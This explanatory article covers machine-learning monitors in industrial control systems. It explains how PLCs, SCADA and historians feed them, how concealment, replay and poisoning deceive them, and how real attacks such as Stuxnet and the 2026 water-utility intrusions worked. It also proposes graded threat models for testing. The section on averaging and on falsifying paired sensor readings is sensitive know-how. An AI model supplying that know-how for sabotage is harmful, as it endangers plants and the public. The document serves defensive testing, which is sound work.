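# Machine-learning monitors in industrial control systems: how they can be deceived and how to test them before use

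## How industrial controllers work and what machine learning watches

Machine-learning monitors in industrial control systems, or learned monitors, are models that use data from factories, power plants and water works to assess whether equipment is running properly. Some raise an alarm when a process departs from its usual behaviour or when unusual traffic crosses the plant's network. Others identify a machine's faults or estimate how long it will last. Their data comes from controllers and networks that a saboteur may also be able to reach, and someone who can alter that data may hide damage, cause false alarms or corrupt what the model learns. Before putting a learned monitor into service, a plant owner needs to consider where its data comes from as well as how often it is right.

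Operational technology (OT) refers to the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, as opposed to office IT. Its main device is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that reads sensors, runs a control program and commands pumps, valves and motors, many times a second. PLCs replaced panels of electrical relays, which had to be rewired to change their logic. *SoK* (López-Morales, Rubio-Medrano and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 133 works on PLC security, dates the first PLC to 1968. Engineers could reprogram it without rewiring, which was its appeal and is now also part of the security problem.

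### The control loop

In this invented example, a water tank has straight sides, a base of 10 m² and a rim at a height of 2.60 m. A pump delivers 36 m³ of water an hour, and customers draw off 18 m³ an hour. While the pump runs, the tank gains 18 m³ an hour, or 0.3 m³ a minute, which raises the level by 3 cm a minute. A PLC stops the pump when the level reaches 2.00 m and starts it again when the level falls to 1.40 m. With the pump off, the level falls at the same 3 cm a minute, so on a normal day it follows a sawtooth pattern, rising for 20 minutes and then falling for 20 minutes.

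NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the standard US government handbook on the subject, describes a control loop as sensors, controllers and actuators acting on a process. In the tank, the sensor measures the water level and sends the value to the PLC. The PLC compares it with the set points (the two marks) and works out a command. The actuator, here the pump's motor starter, carries out the command, the water level changes, and the sensor measures it again.

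The PLC does this in a fixed loop called the scan cycle. It copies the sensor values into a block of memory, runs the control program once on those values, writes the results into a second block and sends them to the actuators. A cycle takes milliseconds and should always take about the same time. If it runs too long, a watchdog timer puts the PLC into a fault mode, as López-Morales and colleagues explain. The program uses only the stored values, so if the stored level is wrong, the program will still apply its rule to it.

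The software above the PLC, called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), gathers data from controllers and shows it to operators. On a single large site, such as a refinery, a distributed control system does much the same job. A control server polls the PLCs at set intervals; NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples. Operators follow the plant on a screen called the human-machine interface and can send new set points back to the PLCs. The server also passes the readings to a historian, a database that stores them for later analysis and often supplies a learned monitor's training data. Engineers write the control program on a separate computer, the engineering workstation, and load it into the PLC from there.

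The polling interval limits what a monitor can detect. The tank's level moves half a millimetre a second, so a PLC with a 10-millisecond scan cycle gets a new value for every 0.005 mm of change. If the historian polls every 60 seconds, it gets one for every 3 cm. A model that reads the historian cannot detect anything that happens and reverses itself between two polls, because the historian never records it.

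Some plants also have a safety instrumented system, separate equipment that brings the plant to a safe state when a hard limit is crossed. It has its own sensors, logic and means of acting. For the tank, this could be a float switch at 2.30 m that cuts the pump's power through its own wiring, whatever the PLC commands. NIST notes that engineers traditionally kept such systems physically apart from the control system, but that some modern designs exchange data with it or combine both functions in one device. An owner has to check how independent the safety system is, because a shared device or network link may give an intruder a way into both.

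### Where learned monitors sit

Engineers commonly sort plant equipment by the Purdue Model, which has levels from 0, the physical process, to 5, the corporate network. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses these levels to map where AI is used in a plant. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this guidance with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries.

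| Purdue level | Typical equipment | Example uses of machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models inside some modern controllers, for local anomaly detection, load balancing or keeping to a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, distributed control systems, operator screens | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble in SCADA data and alert operators |
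| 3: site-wide supervisory | Historians, manufacturing execution systems | Prediction of maintenance needs from historian data; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Office and corporate IT | Joint analysis of OT and IT data, threat detection, workflow tools; large language models mostly belong here |

The table mixes established uses with potential ones, so it doesn't show how common each is. It does help show how many systems the data passes through before reaching a model. A reading of the tank's level goes from the sensor to the PLC, the control server and then the historian before it reaches a model at level 3, and an alteration at any of these steps reaches the model too. A model at level 1 avoids most of these steps, but it has little computing power and runs on the same device that an attacker may have taken over.

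### Four kinds of learned monitor

An **anomaly detector** on process data takes in sensor readings and the states of pumps and valves, usually from SCADA. At each time step it computes a score and, if the score is too high, raises an alarm for the control-room operator. Developers train it mostly on normal operation, because examples of attacks are scarce and collecting them on a live plant could wreck it. The detector therefore needs no list of possible attacks, but its alarm indicates only that the readings do not fit together in the usual way, not what is wrong.

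A network intrusion detector examines which device contacts which, by what protocol, with what command and how often. A tap or a spare port on a network switch copies the traffic without disturbing it, and the alerts go to the security team. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) distinguishes two ways to build a detector. Baseline-based detection, where machine learning is used, finds statistical departures from normal traffic. Specification-based detection relies on people to write down the range of valid behaviour. Both benefit from the fact that plant networks change little from month to month, but a baseline is reliable only if the learning period covered every mode of operation, including the yearly shutdown and the start-up after it. A network detector may also find nothing to flag when a false level of 1.70 m arrives in a well-formed message from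 the usual address at the usual time.

The names for these monitors are inconsistent. *FEVA-ICS* (Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing such models against manipulation, uses "intrusion detection system" for models that read process data from SCADA. It is therefore more reliable to compare products or papers by the inputs their models use than by what the models are called.

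Fault diagnosis means identifying which known fault, if any, a process has. The model again takes process readings as input, but it learns from labelled examples of faults such as a sticking valve, a leak or a worn pump. It outputs the name of a fault, which a process engineer or maintenance crew then acts on. Unless its designers included a "none of these" option, the model will assign a new kind of fault to one of the categories it was trained on.

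Failure prediction estimates when equipment will fail or how much useful life it has left. CISA's AI guidance gives a fictional example in which the owner of an industrial generator wants 30 days' warning of a failure. The model takes in sensor readings and maintenance records. The operations team uses its output to schedule work, and maintenance staff use it to decide what to repair or replace. The owner hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk the example lists is that staff might replace equipment too early. A saboteur would more likely want the model to report a failing generator as healthy, and because the model predicts 30 days ahead, nobody would notice the error for weeks.

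### How an anomaly detector raises an alarm

Many detectors of process anomalies rest on reconstruction error: the gap between the readings a detector receives and its own reconstruction of them. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, set out the method for a detector built on an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its own input. The network takes in the last few time steps of all *n* sensors and puts out a reconstructed value for each sensor at the current step. Since its training data contains only normal operation, it reproduces normal readings well and unusual combinations badly. If *d*ᵢ is the difference between the actual and the reconstructed value of sensor *i*, the reconstruction error is the mean of the squared differences:

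ε = (1/*n*) × (*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*ₙ²)

The detector raises an alarm when ε exceeds a threshold θ.

Suppose the tank has three sensors, for level, inflow and outflow, and each reading is scaled to run from 0 to 1. In a normal minute, the differences between the readings and the model's reconstructions might be 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. Their squares add up to 0.0006, so ε, the mean of the squares, is 0.0002. If the level reading then freezes while the pump keeps running, the model's reconstruction of the level soon differs from the frozen reading by 0.15. This raises ε to about 0.0076, which is above a threshold θ of 0.001 and triggers an alarm.

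Averaging can hide a serious disagreement at one sensor, though, when a plant has many sensors. One of the datasets that Erba and colleagues used has 82. In a plant of that size, the same gap of 0.15 on one sensor adds only 0.0225 ÷ 82, or about 0.00027, to the average. If the other sensors contribute their usual 0.0002, the total stays under 0.0005, too low to trigger an alarm at a threshold of 0.001. The threshold for a larger plant would come from that plant's own data and might be lower.

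The detector that Erba and colleagues studied sets its threshold, θ, at the 99.5th percentile of the error on the training data, so one normal time step in 200 exceeds it. If later operation resembles the training data, a plant that records a reading every 15 minutes would exceed θ about once every two days with nothing wrong, and a plant that records every second would exceed it 432 times a day. To keep these from becoming alarms, the detector averages the error over a window of recent steps: 60 seconds in the dataset with readings every second, and three 15-minute steps in the slower one. A longer window gives fewer false alarms, but it delays real ones and can smooth away a brief disturbance.

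### Why controllers are weak

All this assumes that the readings can be trusted, but the equipment that supplies them gives only limited reason to trust them. One reason is its age. NIST puts the usual lifetime of OT components at 10 to 15 years, and sometimes longer, compared with three to five for office IT. Many of these systems lack encryption, error logging or password protection, and may not have the memory or processing power to add them. Patching is also slow, because the vendor and the owner both have to test an update, and installing it may require an outage that the plant must schedule days or weeks ahead.

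The protocols are the larger gap. *Towards Comprehensively Understanding the Run-time Security of Programmable Logic Controllers* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2022) points out that standard Modbus and the Common Industrial Protocol, both widely used in industrial equipment, leave out encryption and authentication by design. Without authentication, a device cannot check who sent a correctly formed message. Designers could accept this when plants were isolated, but few plants are isolated now. According to CISA's zero-trust guidance, "most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption."

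Secure versions of the protocols have existed for over two decades, according to February 2026 CISA guidance quoted by the trade outlet MeriTalk. Owners often leave the secure options off to make it easier to connect equipment or keep older devices working. Of the missing protections, authentication matters most for a learned monitor because it verifies that a reading, such as a tank's level, came from the right sensor and that nobody changed it on the way. Encryption keeps outsiders from seeing the reading but doesn't by itself provide that assurance.

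CISA's buyer's guide *Secure by Demand* (2025) lists weak authentication, limited logging, and insecure default settings and passwords among the common weaknesses of OT products. It adds that attackers tend to target particular products rather than particular organisations. This makes sense, since a weakness in one model of controller is present at every site that bought it.

Some controllers are also directly reachable from the internet. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), by a company that scans the public internet, counted about 134,000 hosts running industrial-control services in early 2026, up about 4% from 2024. Not all of these are PLCs. In July 2026, when CISA warned of attacks on exposed controllers in waterworks, Censys' *CISA Alert* (2026) gave a narrower count of 4,148 exposed hosts for Rockwell/Allen-Bradley equipment and 4,117 for one Siemens PLC family, the S7-1200.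 Roughly 70% of the 134,000 hosts are on consumer and mobile networks, often because a cellular modem is the only practical link to a remote pump house. A researcher who finds such a device may be able to identify the phone company but not the utility that runs the device, so the utility may never be warned.

Finally, remote reprogramming is a normal function of a PLC. Engineers load a new control program over the network from the engineering workstation, typically with the PLC in program mode. In run mode, the PLC executes its program and may reject a new one, depending on the model and its settings. Many PLCs have a physical key for switching modes, and NIST advises owners to keep it in the "Run" position except during programming. This is a simple and useful precaution, but it does not prevent every remote change. Ma and colleagues describe how PLCs also let remote users change individual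 output values during operation, which can move a valve at once. And because a control program may run for years without an update, staff may rarely look at it and so may not notice that somebody has changed it.

### The vocabulary of attack

Evasion means altering the data a trained model receives so that it gives the wrong answer. In a concealment attack, which is a form of evasion, false readings hide a real disturbance in the plant from an anomaly detector. Ghosh and colleagues also consider the reverse aim, in which the attacker makes normal operation look abnormal, causing so many false alarms that operators stop responding. Poisoning means corrupting the data used to train or retrain a model. Retraining is hard to avoid because models become less accurate as plants change, and each round gives an attacker another chance to poison the data.

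A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, including its threshold, and a black-box attacker does not. Published tests differ in what they allow a black-box attacker to do. Erba and colleagues assume the attacker cannot test inputs on the detector, since a failed attempt might set off the alarm. Ghosh and colleagues let the attacker see whether an alert follows, so the attacker can work by trial and error.

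The effect of an attack also depends on the attacker's position. In the tests of Erba and colleagues, the attacker alters messages between the PLC and SCADA. In the tank example, the PLC would still receive the true level and stop the pump at 2.00 m, but the operator and the monitor would receive false values. Ghosh and colleagues place the attacker between the sensors and the PLC, so the PLC acts on the false values and the attack can change the actual water level.

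### One set of readings, two causes

In this example, the water level starts at 1.40 m with the pump on. After ten minutes the level is 1.70 m, and the reading freezes there. The PLC stops the pump only when the reading reaches 2.00 m, so the pump keeps running. The water passes the high mark at minute 20 and the float switch at minute 30. Without the float switch, it would reach the rim at minute 40.

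A level reading stuck at 1.70 m could mean that the sensor's electronics have failed, or that an intruder on the line between the sensor and the PLC is sending 1.70 m over and over. The historian records the same rows in both cases: level 1.70 m, pump on, inflow 36 m³/h, outflow 18 m³/h. Apart from any deliberate randomness, a model gives identical outputs for identical inputs, so no amount of training will let it distinguish the two causes from these readings. An anomaly detector may well raise an alarm, because the level can't stay flat while the tank gains 18 m³ an hour. A fault-diagnosis model would probably report a stuck level sensor. That diagnosis is correct and useful if the sensor has failed, but if an intruder is sending the readings, the maintenance crew will fit a new sensor and the false readings will continue.

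An intruder who can also alter the outflow reading can explain the flat level by setting the outflow to 36 m³/h, so that as much water appears to leave as arrives. The readings then match those of a tank on a hot afternoon when customers are drawing 36 m³/h, and the detector has no inconsistency to find. The float switch still trips at 2.30 m because it doesn't depend on the level sensor or the network. A technician at the tank could also compare the sensor's own display with the value in the PLC. If the display shows 2.10 m and the PLC holds 1.70 m, the sensor is fine and the value is changing somewhere between the sensor and the PLC.

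## Who attacks industrial controllers, and with what access

In the tank example, the detector could find a contradiction when an intruder falsified one reading but not when the intruder falsified two. The result of any test therefore depends on what the tester assumes an attacker can read, alter and know. Engineers call a written version of those assumptions a threat model.

### What a threat model contains

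A threat model for the tank must be specific enough to test against, which "somebody might tamper with the level sensor" is not. For example, suppose the attacker wants the tank to overflow before anyone notices. They can read the level, the flows and the pump's state, but they can alter only the level, on the line between the sensor and the PLC. They know that the pump stops at 2.00 m and starts at 1.40 m, but not where the monitor's alarm threshold lies. If they succeed and the float switch also fails, water spills over the rim at 18 m³ an hour until someone stops the pump.

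That description covers the attacker's goal, access and knowledge, and the physical consequence the owner fears. The goal determines what counts as a successful attack. If the attacker hopes to wear operators down with false alarms, for example, every alarm is a success. The attacker's access determines which readings the tester may change, and the attacker's knowledge determines whether the tester may look inside the model or try inputs on it. An alarm must come early enough to prevent the consequence. In the earlier example, the reading froze 30 minutes before the water would have reached the rim, so an alarm 35 minutes after the freeze would be useless.

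Access needs the most careful description because reading data and altering it are separate abilities. An attacker who can read every sensor but alter none can still learn the plant's daily pattern and keep a copy of a normal day's data. One who can alter readings without seeing them has to guess which false values look plausible. The attacker's position also matters. The table below shows the effect of introducing a false tank level at four different points when the monitor takes its data from the historian.

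| Where the level changes | Level the PLC acts on | Level on the operator's screen | Level the monitor receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the sensor and the PLC | False | False | False |
| Between the PLC and the SCADA server | True | False | False |
| On the operator's screen only | True | False | True |
| In the historian only | True | True | False |

If an attacker falsifies only the operators' screen, the monitor could expose the attack, provided its alert reaches someone by a route other than that screen. Changing only the historian gives an attacker little immediate benefit, since the PLC and the operators still have the true level, but the false values can end up in the monitor's next round of training.

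An attacker who deceives a monitor that can send commands as well as read data can use it to move equipment. *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Among AI systems already operating in plants, 26% could write data or commands back to the control system. For another 26%, the respondents did not know, so those owners cannot yet fill in the access part of a threat model.

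### Stuxnet and the replayed readings

Stuxnet, a computer worm that came to light in 2010, carried out the best-known sabotage of industrial controllers. It attacked the PLCs at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control network had no internet connection, and the worm probably arrived on a USB drive. It damaged the centrifuges, which spin at high speed to separate uranium isotopes, by changing their speed. During the sabotage, it played back readings it had recorded from normal operation, so operators saw a healthy plant. Iran took about 1,000 centrifuges out of service in late 2009 or early 2010, but nobody outside the plant knows how many of them Stuxnet had broken. Most accounts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it.

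Whoever wrote Stuxnet needed detailed engineering knowledge of one plant and the ability to change both the commands and the readings. For a learned monitor, the most important part of the attack is the replay of recorded readings. Each reading had been true when it was recorded, so a detector trained on normal operation would have been unlikely to raise an alarm. But the recording could not respond to new commands, so an operator who changed a set point during the replay would have seen no effect on the screen.

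Attackers still get in through portable devices. In the SANS survey, 24% of respondents named devices such as USB drives and engineers' laptops as an entry point, up from 15% a year earlier.

### From defaced screens to altered programs

Most later attackers have needed much less skill. In November 2023 a group known as CyberAv3ngers, which US agencies link to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, began a campaign that compromised at least 75 controllers in the United States, including at least 34 in water and wastewater systems. The attackers exploited default or missing passwords, according to TechRadar's *'We need to stop confusing compliance with security'*. Outside Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, a controller at a pumping station that serves two townships displayed the message "You have been hacked". The operators took it offline and ran the station by hand, according to Hammer's *The Password Was Still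 the Factory Default*, a summary of the official record.

An overflowing tank is also a realistic consequence of an attack. Hammer writes that in January 2024, attackers from a group with links to Russia guessed the password of a control screen in Muleshoe, Texas, and a water tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes. At 18 m³ an hour, the example tank would lose between 9 and 13.5 m³ in that time.

The Iran-linked attacks had become more invasive by 2026. The FBI, CISA and other US agencies described them in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory published in April and updated in July. Since at least March, the attackers had disrupted PLCs in local government, water and energy. They copied the project files that hold a controller's program and configuration, changed or deleted parts of the logic, and altered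 the data on operators' screens and SCADA displays. At one site they loaded a project file that kept the ordinary program running but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. Some changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe state with no warning to operators.

These two kinds of tampering affect a learned monitor differently. If an attacker removes the tank's high-level alarm but leaves the readings alone, the monitor still receives a level that climbs past 2.00 m, and it may be the only thing left to raise an alarm. If the attacker alters the values in SCADA, the monitor may receive the same false level as the operator, so an attacker could deceive it without knowing it exists.

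*The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' research arm Unit 42, traces the same group's move from defacing screens to manipulating safety controls. Unit 42 found targets in water, wastewater and energy in the United States and Britain. The attackers spent 18 months setting up and rotating rented servers that ran commercial engineering software, according to IntelFusions' summary of the research, *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026). They needed no custom malware, and their traffic could resemble authorised engineering work. The commands themselves might look normal, so a network intrusion detector would have to flag them for coming from an unfamiliar computer or at an unusual hour.

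### The water attacks of July 2026

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers struck the operational technology of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The treatment plant in Braham went offline, and the city asked residents to use less water (The Hacker News, *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline*, 2026). In Plymouth, officials found compromised PLCs at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations, disconnected them from the cellular network and ran the sites by hand (ASIS International, *OT Experts Call For More Controls*). At another plant, staff restored a backup and had it running again in 90 minutes. Customers noticed nothing because the water tower usually holds two days' supply.

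Within days, the attacks proved to be more widespread. On 30 July, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency warned in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents. The intruders had changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, which locked the operators out. Some utilities had flooding, and some lost water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. At least one utility also found altered control programs at several sites. CISA later counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that attackers had targeted during July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*.

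These attackers mostly cut off data rather than forging it. If the tank's PLC no longer answers at its usual address, the historian receives no new level readings. Some data systems fill such a gap with the last good value. The record would then show a level stuck at 1.70 m, as in the earlier example, even though nobody had sent a false reading. Tests should therefore include missing data, even if the threat model covers only the crudest attackers.

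Minnesota's officials did not name a culprit. CyberAv3ngers claimed responsibility, and the Washington think tank CSIS, in *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, considered Iran the likely source, though the US government had not confirmed it. CSIS argued that the attacks were opportunistic and unsophisticated because the intruders took advantage of default passwords, missing authentication and equipment that anyone could reach online. This is a persuasive account of how they got in, but weaker evidence of what they are capable of, since an attacker has no reason to use a difficult method where a default password works. Unit 42's findings about the rented servers also suggest more preparation than the break-ins required.

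### Reconnaissance of Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and four other agencies published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). Unlike the July warnings, it mainly concerned preparation for future attacks. The most targeted sectors were critical manufacturing, energy, water and wastewater, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities. The attackers used AI to write exploitation scripts that could read from and write to controllers, and disguised the scripts as legitimate monitoring tools.

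The agencies judged that the activity was probably persistent reconnaissance in preparation for disrupting plants later. They assessed that the attackers were refining their techniques against particular controllers and using read access to understand possible targets. Whatever the attackers intended, read access would help them learn what normal data looks like, which they would need to know to imitate it convincingly.

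A hostile script that reads large numbers of values from PLCs can be mistaken for the software that collects data for a learned monitor, because that software does the same thing. To tell them apart, the owner needs a list of which programs, on which computers, should be reading each controller. The NSA and its partners also advise looking for configuration changes that have no matching work order. A detector that receives only network traffic cannot do this, because the work orders are in the maintenance system.

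Hammer cites a US warning from February 2024 that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had been inside American infrastructure networks for at least five years. Access to a utility's network does not by itself give an intruder the process readings. But an intruder who could read the historian for five years could have seen five yearly shutdowns, possibly more than the monitor had in its training data.

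### Freezers and power stations

Attackers have also targeted controllers outside utilities. KJZZ's *A new cold war* (2026) describes a May 2026 attack on a large food plant in Israel, based on the account of Omri Segev Moyal, whose firm Profero handled the response. During the night, the intruders changed the safety limits on the industrial freezers, disabled alerts and ran the compressors until they failed. An engineer discovered the damage after smelling smoke. Production stopped for more than a week while the plant waited for parts.

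On 11 October, attackers overrode the temperature controls of commercial refrigerators across France. French investigators counted about 700 targeted sites and at least 15 fires, The New Arab reported in *France accuses Iran of cyberattack on European fridges*. France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a unit of the Revolutionary Guards; US agencies treat the name as an alias of CyberAv3ngers. Iran routinely denies such operations. The same attackers caused moderate disruption at several small French hydroelectric sites, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *France Attributes Supermarket Refrigeration Sabotage to Iran's IRGC* (2026). In early November a second wave, which France's report did not cover, reached businesses in at least 11 European countries and refrigerators at the French blood service.

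In the summer, an attack by suspected Iranian hackers kept a British power plant offline for four days, as Zorz reported in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026).

### Four levels of attacker

These incidents are enough to build a graded threat model, shown in the table below. At each level, the attacker has more access and knowledge than at the level above it in the table. The table uses the tank as its example, and an owner would replace the last column with the worst plausible outcomes at their own plant.

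| Level | Goal | Can read | Can alter | Knowledge of the process | Knowledge of the monitor | Consequence feared at the tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opportunist | Quick, visible disruption | One exposed PLC | Its settings, passwords and commands, but no planned false readings | Almost none | None | Operators lose sight of the tank, which overflows or runs empty |
| 2. Reprogrammer | Damage that operators notice late | Everything one PLC holds, including its program | The program, its alarms and the values that the PLC reports | Whatever the program reveals, such as the 1.40 m and 2.00 m marks | None, and no chance to try inputs on it | The pump keeps running past 2.00 m with its stop rule and alarm gone |
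| 3. Resident | Damage at a chosen moment, or a weakened monitor | All readings, for months | Readings in SCADA and the historian, as well as PLC programs | Normal patterns through the seasons | Black-box, but sees whether an alert follows | False readings hide a failing pump until the supply stops, or teach the monitor that they are normal |
| 4. Specialist | Lasting, hidden damage | All readings | All networked readings, including those that the PLC acts on | Full engineering knowledge | White-box: the model and its threshold | The tank overflows, or the pump wears out, while every networked reading looks normal |

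The opportunist is based on the 2023 campaign, the Muleshoe attack and most of the July 2026 water attacks. The reprogrammer matches the Iran-linked intrusions in the April advisory and, roughly, the attack on the Israeli food plant. Public evidence shows that attackers at both levels have caused disruption or damage.

The evidence for the resident is thinner. The August advisory and the Volt Typhoon warning both describe attackers who gather access and information, but neither describes one who then used months of plant data to falsify readings. The specialist is modeled on Stuxnet, with the added assumption of white-box knowledge of a learned monitor. Stuxnet's developers knew the process and controlled the readings, but there is no sign that they faced such a monitor. The assumption is cautious, because models leak in ordinary ways. A vendor may sell the same model to many plants, and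 an intruder on the engineering network may copy the file.

A small utility whose controllers sit behind a cellular modem should test its monitor at least against the reprogrammer, since attackers with that much access have already attacked similar plants. If the monitor retrains on data from the historian, the utility should also test against the resident. Testing against the specialist covers a worst case, and failing that test need not rule a monitor out. The owner can use the result to judge how much the plant would have to rely on other protections against such an attacker.

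An attacker can also move up from one level to the next. Someone who gets into a PLC through a default password and copies its project file learns the tank's two marks and how the pump responds to them. It is therefore safer to assign a level based on what the plant's equipment would let an intruder do than on which group seems likely to target the plant.

None of the four levels includes the float switch. If a safety system is not fully separate from ordinary control, the owner should add the safety system's readings and limits to the list of what an attacker can alter. Some of the controllers targeted in the August campaign were built for safety functions.

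### What AI changes

AI has so far changed attackers' speed and knowledge more than how they get in. In the SANS survey, 44% of respondents named internet-reachable devices as an initial entry point, up from 33% in 2025, and 39% had seen automated scanning and exploitation of such devices. Yet the survey found that the entry points were "largely the same ones from last year". An obscure controller at a remote pump house used to have some protection because few people would find it or bother to learn how it worked. Automated scanning now makes it easy to find, and AI models are making it easier to understand.

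The NSA and its partners concluded that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time an attacker needs to develop working scripts. In one experiment, researchers at the security company Forescout used AI to adapt an attack from one PLC model to another in 8 hours and 32 minutes for $535.74, though with significant human help, ITPro reported in *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*. AI models have improved since then, so they probably need less help now.

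AI can also give attackers knowledge of their victim. In January 2026, intruders used Anthropic's model Claude to survey the office network of a Mexican water utility they had broken into. The model identified equipment connected to the water control system, and a login screen with a single password, as possible ways in. The industrial-security company Dragos investigated the case, and its chief executive described it to Japanese reporters in November, according to HeadTopics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも*. Many office intruders would not have recognised such equipment or known why it mattered.

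At the Israeli food plant, Moyal saw the attackers go very quickly from trying simple changes to understanding the freezers' configuration. They then tried one combination of settings after another until a compressor failed, at a pace he thought no human could manage. He took this as a sign of AI. The rapid gain in understanding is better evidence of AI than the pace, because an ordinary script can also try settings quickly. Whether or not they used AI, the attackers made up for missing process knowledge with fast trial and error on the real equipment. A monitor that still received true readings might have flagged a freezer whose settings kept changing in the middle of the night.

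In the threat model, AI mainly affects the two knowledge columns. It may let an opportunist work out what a copied control program does, and so act as a reprogrammer. It could also help an attacker calculate false readings that agree with one another, although investigators have not reported that in any of these attacks. AI does much less for an attacker who cannot reach the controller. In Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026), Benny Czarny, who heads the security company OPSWAT, concluded from the August advisory that owners should first remove the attacker's path to the critical system. His company sells products for that purpose, but the July attacks support his advice. TechRadar reported that 791 controllers of one targeted model were still reachable online on 17 November, nearly four months after the attacks.

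### Has anyone deceived a learned monitor?

Investigators did not report deliberate deception of a learned monitor in any of these incidents, although researchers have achieved it in laboratories. When attackers falsified data, they deceived human operators, as with Stuxnet's replay at Natanz and the altered displays of 2026. The closest case is the August campaign, in which the scripts imitated monitoring tools to escape detection. Such a disguise might also get past a network intrusion detector, but the agencies mention only security teams.

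The SANS survey is only weak evidence to the contrary. It found that 58% of respondents reported seeing adaptive malware designed to evade OT detection in the past year, but this broad category includes malware that changes its own code to escape a virus scanner, which evades detection without sending false readings. The figure also reflects what respondents believed they had seen, and nobody has published the cases behind it in enough detail to check.

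The lack of a known case of an attacker deceiving a learned monitor may simply mean that attackers have not needed to. Someone who can delete the alarm logic or lock the operators out altogether gains little from studying a model. Many of the victims were small water systems and shops, which may not have had a learned monitor to deceive. Attackers will have more reason to try as such monitors spread and owners begin to rely on them.

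Successful deception would also be hard to recognise afterwards. If false readings hide a pump's decline, the historian records a healthy pump, and its eventual breakdown looks like ordinary wear. An investigator would need an independent measurement to show that the record was wrong. Victims and governments also withhold technical details, as Minnesota did while its investigation continued.

The lack of publicly known cases is weak evidence that attackers don't try to deceive learned monitors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten of the attacked plants had a learned monitor, that one attacker in ten tried to deceive it, and that half of those attempts later became public. Each plant then had a 5% chance of producing a known case, so the chance that all ten produced none is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

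The record is better evidence about priorities. Attackers have repeatedly disabled alarms, altered displays and taken over exposed controllers, so securing a PLC that is open to the internet should come before hardening a model against a specialist who knows its internals. If deception does occur, the owner can find it only with a copy of the readings that the intruder could not reach. At the Israeli food plant, the attackers destroyed the forensic evidence before they left.

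## Measuring how well a monitor detects trouble

Before testing a monitor against manipulation, its owner has to measure how much trouble it detects with true readings, how soon it does so, and how often it raises a false alarm. Otherwise, if the monitor misses an attack that comes with forged readings, the owner won't know whether it would have caught the same attack with true ones.

To measure how well a monitor detects trouble, engineers can split the plant's records by date. They train the model on the oldest part, set the alarm threshold on the next part, and leave the most recent part untouched until the test. A random split would be misleading, because a reading from 10:00:01 could land in the training data and the almost identical one from 10:00:02 in the test. The engineers usually have to stage the attacks for the test on a rig or in a simulation, and record when each one starts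 and ends.

### The basic measures

Suppose a monitor decides once a second whether to raise an alarm. An attack second with an alarm is a true positive (TP), and one without is a false negative (FN). A normal second with an alarm is a false positive (FP), and one without is a true negative (TN). Most of the usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN), the share of attack seconds that the monitor flags
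- precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP), the share of flagged seconds that belong to an attack
- false-alarm rate = FP ÷ (FP + TN), the share of normal seconds that the monitor flags
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), an average that is low if either one is low

Accuracy, the share of seconds that the monitor classifies correctly, is of little use for measuring detection because attacks are rare. If a plant is under attack for one hour a year, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate.

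Detection delay is the time from the start of an attack to the first alarm, which none of the ratios measure. In the tank example, the water reaches the rim 30 minutes after the level reading freezes. If the attack lasts an hour, a monitor that flags only the first half and one that flags only the second half both have a recall of 50%, but the former raises its first alarm immediately and the latter only as the water starts to spill.

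### Rare attacks and frequent false alarms

A monitor with a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% can still have low precision if attacks are rare. If it decides once a second, it wrongly flags about 86 of the 86,400 seconds in a day, or about 31,500 seconds a year. Suppose there is one hour-long attack in that year and recall is 80%. The monitor then flags 2,880 of the attack's 3,600 seconds, and precision is 2,880 ÷ (2,880 + 31,532), or about 8%, so more than nine in ten flagged seconds are false alarms. To raise precision to 50% with the same recall, the engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about one second in 11,000.

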